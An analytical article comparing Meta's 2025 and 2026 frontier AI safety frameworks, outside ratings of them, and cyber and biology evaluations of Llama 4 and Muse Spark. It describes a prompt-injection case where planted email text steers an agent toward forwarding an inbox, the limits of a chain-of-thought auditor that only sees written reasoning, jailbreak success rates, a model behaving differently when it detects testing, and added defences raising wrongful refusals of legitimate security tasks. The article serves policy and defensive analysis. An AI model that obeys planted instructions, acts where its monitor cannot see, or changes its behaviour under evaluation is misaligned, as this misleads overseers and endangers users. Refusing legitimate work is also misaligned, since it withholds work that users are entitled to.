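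Tyler Johnston, director of the watchdog group the Midas Project, rated the companies' policies in an online tracker. The group's press release, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, praised many companies for addressing biological weapons, cybersecurity, model autonomy and deception. Meta's framework covers biological weapons and cybersecurity but has no outcomes for model autonomy or deception.

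METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies without grading them. In March 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Meta under eight of nine common elements, including conditions for halting deployment and development. The missing element was a timetable for evaluations. By December, METR listed Meta under all nine. A listing means that a company's policy contains some provision of that kind, however weak.

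Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management group SaferAI, graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write.

| Area | Meta | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 23% | 16% | 32% |
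| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 27% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 20% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 15% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% |

Meta did best at describing what could go wrong. It scored 41% for modelling how a threat might unfold, the highest of any company, and 75% for specifying the outcomes it wanted to prevent. It was weakest at saying who would act on the findings and how well its safeguards had to work. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for its safeguard standards because it promised to reduce risks to "moderate levels" without defining the term.

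That low score matters for Purple Llama because, without a numerical standard, Meta's framework has no threshold for judging Llama Guard's published error rates. A framework could require, for example, that attackers get past the filters less than 1% of the time, and Meta could then test Llama Guard against that figure. No company scored above 10% for setting standards of this kind.

The reviewers judged what companies had written down, not whether they followed it or whether their tools worked. This helps to explain why other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, the website for which Stein-Perlman assessed companies, considered a broader range of safety practices. It gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind.

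The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also looked beyond the written policies. Eight experts graded eight companies using evidence gathered up to November 2025, and gave Meta a D overall (1.10 out of 4.3). Its safety framework earned a D+, the fourth-best score, and its actual risk assessments earned a D. The reviewers liked Meta's focus on outcomes, but thought that it set the trigger for mitigations too high and left it unclear who had the authority to act. They also recommended more caution about releasing weights.

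### Llama 4 as a test

The first major opportunity to apply the framework came in April 2025, when Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models. As quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Meta's model card (a summary of the models' design and testing) lists three critical risk areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, child safety, and help with cyberattacks.

Meta said it had used expert-designed tests to see whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help attackers with chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute found no details of the tests' scope or methods and no classification under the framework. Meta disclosed somewhat more about cyber risks. It had modelled threats, identified the abilities an attacker would need from a model and built challenges to test for them. These abilities included automating attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.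 This testing resembles the process in the framework, so Meta may well have followed it. But the institute's summary of the cyber testing lists no scores or threshold for Meta.

OpenAI and Google disclosed more than Meta did. OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5 as "High" capability for biological and chemical risks under its own framework. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyber uplift but had not reached the threshold itself. xAI, like Meta, gave no classification for its model, Grok 4.

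Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue entry for the smaller model, advises developers to deploy the Purple Llama safeguards Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield alongside the model. This advice is about how others should use a model that Meta had already decided to release.

Meta had promised to withhold high-risk models, so if it applied the framework to Llama 4, it must have considered the model moderate risk when it released it. It is uncertain whether Meta had to apply the framework, because the document defines frontier AI in two ways. The opening section covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul text does, while the glossary covers only those that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, Meta could release a model equal to the best in the world without applying the framework to it.

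## The 2026 framework and Meta's newer models

Meta replaced that glossary definition on 8 April 2026, when it published the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (dated 7 April). Under it, Meta counts a model as frontier AI if the model is likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones anywhere, if it is likely to match a model that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or if Meta used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. A new flagship that only equalled the best in the world would almost certainly qualify, because it would be more capable than Meta's earlier models.

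California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same figure of 10²⁶. It requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models on this scale to publish a safety framework and follow it. For Meta's largest models, the law therefore made part of the company's voluntary Seoul pledge mandatory, though it lets each company set its own thresholds.

On the day it published the framework, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. It kept the weights private, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the release a clean break from the Llama line. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the change log at the end of the framework gives a more mixed picture.

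### Easier to cross a line, easier to carry on

| Threshold | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 | Test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Deploy | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |

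A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential controlling factor. An attacker's model can be a material factor even if the attacker might have succeeded without it, so the new critical threshold should cover models that the old one would not have covered.

The high threshold has changed less. In the log, Meta presents "substantially contribute" as a replacement for "uniquely enable" at both levels, but in 2025 the high threshold already required only significant uplift. It is unclear whether a "material factor" is a lower bar than significant uplift.

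The new wording also partly closes the loophole for models that only match a rival's. In the cyber scenarios, Meta now compares the cost of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so another company's dangerous model should no longer make Meta's look harmless. But the glossary still lists existing AI models among the resources that the control group in an uplift study may use, so the loophole could remain in chemistry and biology, where Meta may use human studies.

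The change from "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations" is partly a retreat. Meta may now continue work on a critical model once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. Work would probably still pause, because Meta says the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", but Meta's own officials can now end the pause. At the high threshold, Meta would already withhold the model under the old rule while trying to reduce its risk to moderate, and the new rule mostly specifies what happens if Meta succeeds.

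I think more models will cross a risk threshold, but that crossing one will matter less. Much more now depends on whether the safeguards work.

Two named officials, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk rating and decide on release. This addresses the complaint from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that it was unclear who had the authority to act, although the same two people make both decisions. Meta had published no risk classification for Llama 4, but it promised a preparedness report for each frontier release, with test results, safeguards, the reasons for releasing the model and an explanation of anything it redacts.

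The new framework also includes some of the numbers missing from the old one. As an example of an acceptable safeguard, Meta says a system should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test that includes information useful for making biological weapons. This is progress, because Stelling and colleagues had criticised the old framework for having no standard of this kind. But the minimum falls to 40% under a typical set of attacks, so a system could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of disguised requests.

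The framework also adds a new risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

Meta cited the Seoul commitments at the start of the 2025 framework, but the 2026 text doesn't mention them. The omission doesn't by itself mean that Meta has abandoned the commitments, and the new document still contains thresholds, measures and public reporting. But someone who read only the 2026 framework wouldn't learn that Meta had promised governments and other companies that it would have them.

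### Purple Llama's new role

CyberSecEval no longer appears in the framework's passage on cyber testing. Meta's example of a first-round test is now Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges built by outside researchers. Three other Purple Llama tools appear instead.

LlamaFirewall is the only one of the three that protects a running system. Meta says it deploys the tool to help detect and prevent attacks such as prompt injection, by running classifiers on incoming text and auditing the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). The framework links to Prompt Guard 2 for the classifiers. In the audit, another model checks whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's request.

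If a planted instruction gets past the classifier, the assistant that summarises email may start to reason about forwarding the inbox to a stranger. The auditor can catch that because forwarding mail has nothing to do with writing a summary. But it can only check what the model writes down, so it has little to check when an agent acts without visible reasoning.

The 2025 framework named no Purple Llama safeguard, so Meta's statement that it uses LlamaFirewall is a real change. However, Meta cites LlamaFirewall as an example and does not require its use.

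AutoPatchBench and CyberSOCEval are both tests in CyberSecEval 4. AutoPatchBench measures how well AI systems repair security flaws in software. CyberSOCEval, whose data the security company CrowdStrike hosts, measures how well models do the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Meta cites both as ways to help defenders keep up. They could help a hospital choose a model to sort its security alerts, but a good score would not show that the model is safe to release, because a model that is good at finding flaws to repair may also be good at finding ones to exploit.

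### A model at the 75% line

Suppose Meta tests a new model on simple hacking challenges. In each, the model gets ten separate tries, without hints, to break into a single, lightly defended target and find a hidden piece of text as proof. It solves 80% of the web challenges at least once, and fewer than 75% in every other category.

Meta's threshold for harder tests is 75% in any one category, so this model goes on to them. A model can meet the threshold while failing most of its attempts, which is sensible for a first check. If it had the same 15% chance of success on every try, its chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

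Meta now provisionally rates the model high and will not deploy it in the planned way until the harder tests are done. In one kind, the model must break into a network of several machines with standard defences, gaining more access as it goes. In another, it must find and exploit serious flaws in a large, real program. Meta gives two examples of results that would confirm the high rating:

- the model completes one realistic corporate network challenge within ten tries without setting off an alert;
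- it produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

If the model can do nothing of the kind, its rating returns to moderate. If it completes one network challenge, the rating is high, and Meta needs safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

If Meta hosts the model, LlamaFirewall can give limited help against the main concern here, a user who wants to break into a company. Its classifier might recognise a familiar jailbreak in the user's prompt, but a plain request for help with an attack contains no injection to detect. Safety training, misuse filters and account monitoring would do more. LlamaFirewall is better suited to stopping an outsider from hijacking somebody else's agent, which becomes more important when the agent is good at hacking.

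If Meta plans to publish a model's weights, the tests are harder to pass. Meta also fine-tunes the model to bring out its hacking ability and assumes that attackers can retrain it. Such an attacker would run the model without LlamaFirewall. Unless Meta finds a safeguard that survives retraining, the risk stays high, and "Deploy with mitigations" has nearly the same effect as "Do not release" for open weights.

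### The first two Muse Spark models

The results below come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which followed in July.

| | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, within ten tries | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Known flaws reproduced in real software, one try | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| Attacks completed across several machines | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
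| Cyber rating before safeguards | Moderate | High not ruled out |
| Chemical and biological rating before safeguards | High | High |

Muse Spark's evaluation went almost the same way as the imaginary model's. It crossed the 75% threshold and went on to harder tests, which the security company Irregular also ran independently. It solved 19 of 27 challenges that each tested a single skill, but could not combine those skills into a complete attack on any of the ten networks. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate.

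Muse Spark 1.1 completed one of the ten network attacks, once in 20 attempts. In another test, it had two hours to turn each of 869 known vulnerabilities into a working attack and succeeded with five. Both rates are low, but the framework's examples require only one success, so Meta was right not to rule out a high rating.

Other companies' models did far better. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 of the 869 in the same time, though with a different set-up. The new test seems to have made some difference, because under the 2025 wording Meta could have argued that Muse Spark 1.1 added little to what attackers already had.

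Meta released the model anyway, both to outside developers and in Meta AI, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. It has published some of the evidence. When testers used jailbreaks designed to work with any harmful request, the model alone helped with cyber misuse 5.7% of the time, compared with 2.8% once Meta added its system-level defences. The defences also made the model wrongly refuse more legitimate agentic security tasks, 9.0% compared with 4.7% without them. The three rival models refused between 0% and 2.5% of these tasks.

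Meta reasonably keeps other safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers. But the framework has no pass mark for cyber safeguards like the one it suggests for biology, so outsiders can't check whether a 2.8% attack success rate justifies a rating of "moderate". Muse Spark's safeguards easily passed the biology mark, refusing 98% of BioTIER requests and more than 90% under each of five standard attacks. Those attacks used fixed templates, however, and Meta said it still planned to investigate attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

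Apollo Research, an outside group, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any other model it had examined. This casts doubt on any result that depends on the model's good behaviour. Meta's follow-up found signs that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities or the decision to launch.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. This version has the same risk ratings as Muse Spark.

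### Which Purple Llama tools Meta used

CyberSecEval still appears in these reports, but in a smaller role. Meta used two of its tests to measure how often the models write insecure code, with Code Shield detecting the insecure code. Muse Spark's code was free of known insecure patterns 62.0% of the time when the model continued existing code and 69.5% when it wrote from instructions. For Muse Spark 1.1, the figures were 71.3% and 77.3%, which Meta called a great improvement.

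I doubt that much of the new model's gain over Muse Spark is real. The April figures count a single try, while Meta labels the July figures as results over five. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both reports, and its scores rose by about eight points between them, from 56.7% to 65.0% and from 70.4% to 78.0%. Muse Spark's old scores appear unchanged in the July comparison. Meta seems to have compared the new model's five-try score with Muse Spark's one-try score, and that alone could explain most of the gain.

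Meta also tested the models with 501 prompts from CyberSecEval 2 that ask a model to misuse a code interpreter, the tool that lets it run programs. Muse Spark 1.1 gave an extremely malicious answer to about 2% of the English prompts, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor. Meta considered the two models similarly robust. The catastrophic cyber rating depended on harder challenges from other sources, not on this test or the insecure-code tests.

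The evidence on prompt injection is more encouraging. In AgentDojo, a test in which planted text tries to make an agent misuse its tools, attackers succeeded against Muse Spark on 11.7% of first attempts and 33.2% of the time within five attempts. For Muse Spark 1.1, those figures fell to 0.7% and 2.5%. Meta ran the tests without system-level defences, so the improvement came from the model itself and isn't evidence for LlamaFirewall. Meta does refer to "an injection detector" when discussing added protection, but this may or may not be LlamaFirewall.

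Developers still have reason to use such a tool. In a harder test with 30 pairs of tasks, where the agent did research on simulated web pages, injections succeeded against the original Muse Spark 77.3% of the time on the first attempt. Meta advises developers who build on Muse Spark 1.1 to add their own safeguards, restrict which tools the agent can use and isolate its workspace.

### Open weights return

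Meta resumed publishing model weights on 10 August 2026 with the release of Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a group of models designed to run on a laptop. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg published a long essay criticising American "restrictions" that he said benefited foreign laboratories. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, and that Meta also announced an independent board structure to govern model releases.

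Llama's terms forbade Ben, who runs models on his own machine, from removing safety measures. The Apache licence has no such ban, so he can now retrain the model without breaking its licence.

Meta still offers developers Purple Llama's safeguards alongside its newer models. The menu on the *Muse Spark 1.3* page of its developer site lists Llama Protections, the company's name for its safeguards, and the Llama Defenders Program for security teams. However, these listings are weak evidence that anyone is still improving the tools.

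Muse Glimmer may be too small to count as frontier AI under the framework. Muse Spark 1.2 is a more serious test of the framework. Meta launched it with closed weights five days before Glimmer, and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to open the weights within weeks.

Meta's framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for an updated preparedness report. The earlier work on the Muse Spark family would not be enough. Meta did not test what would happen if somebody retrained Muse Spark for harm, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Before safeguards, both Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 were rated high for chemical and biological risk. Meta reduced that risk with refusals, filters and monitoring, none of which it could enforce if people ran the models on their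 own computers.

If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable as its predecessors, Meta's own rules would require a different argument for publishing its weights. Meta could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, then retrain it as an attacker would and show that the knowledge does not come back. Meta could not base that argument on LlamaFirewall or Llama Guard, however well they worked.
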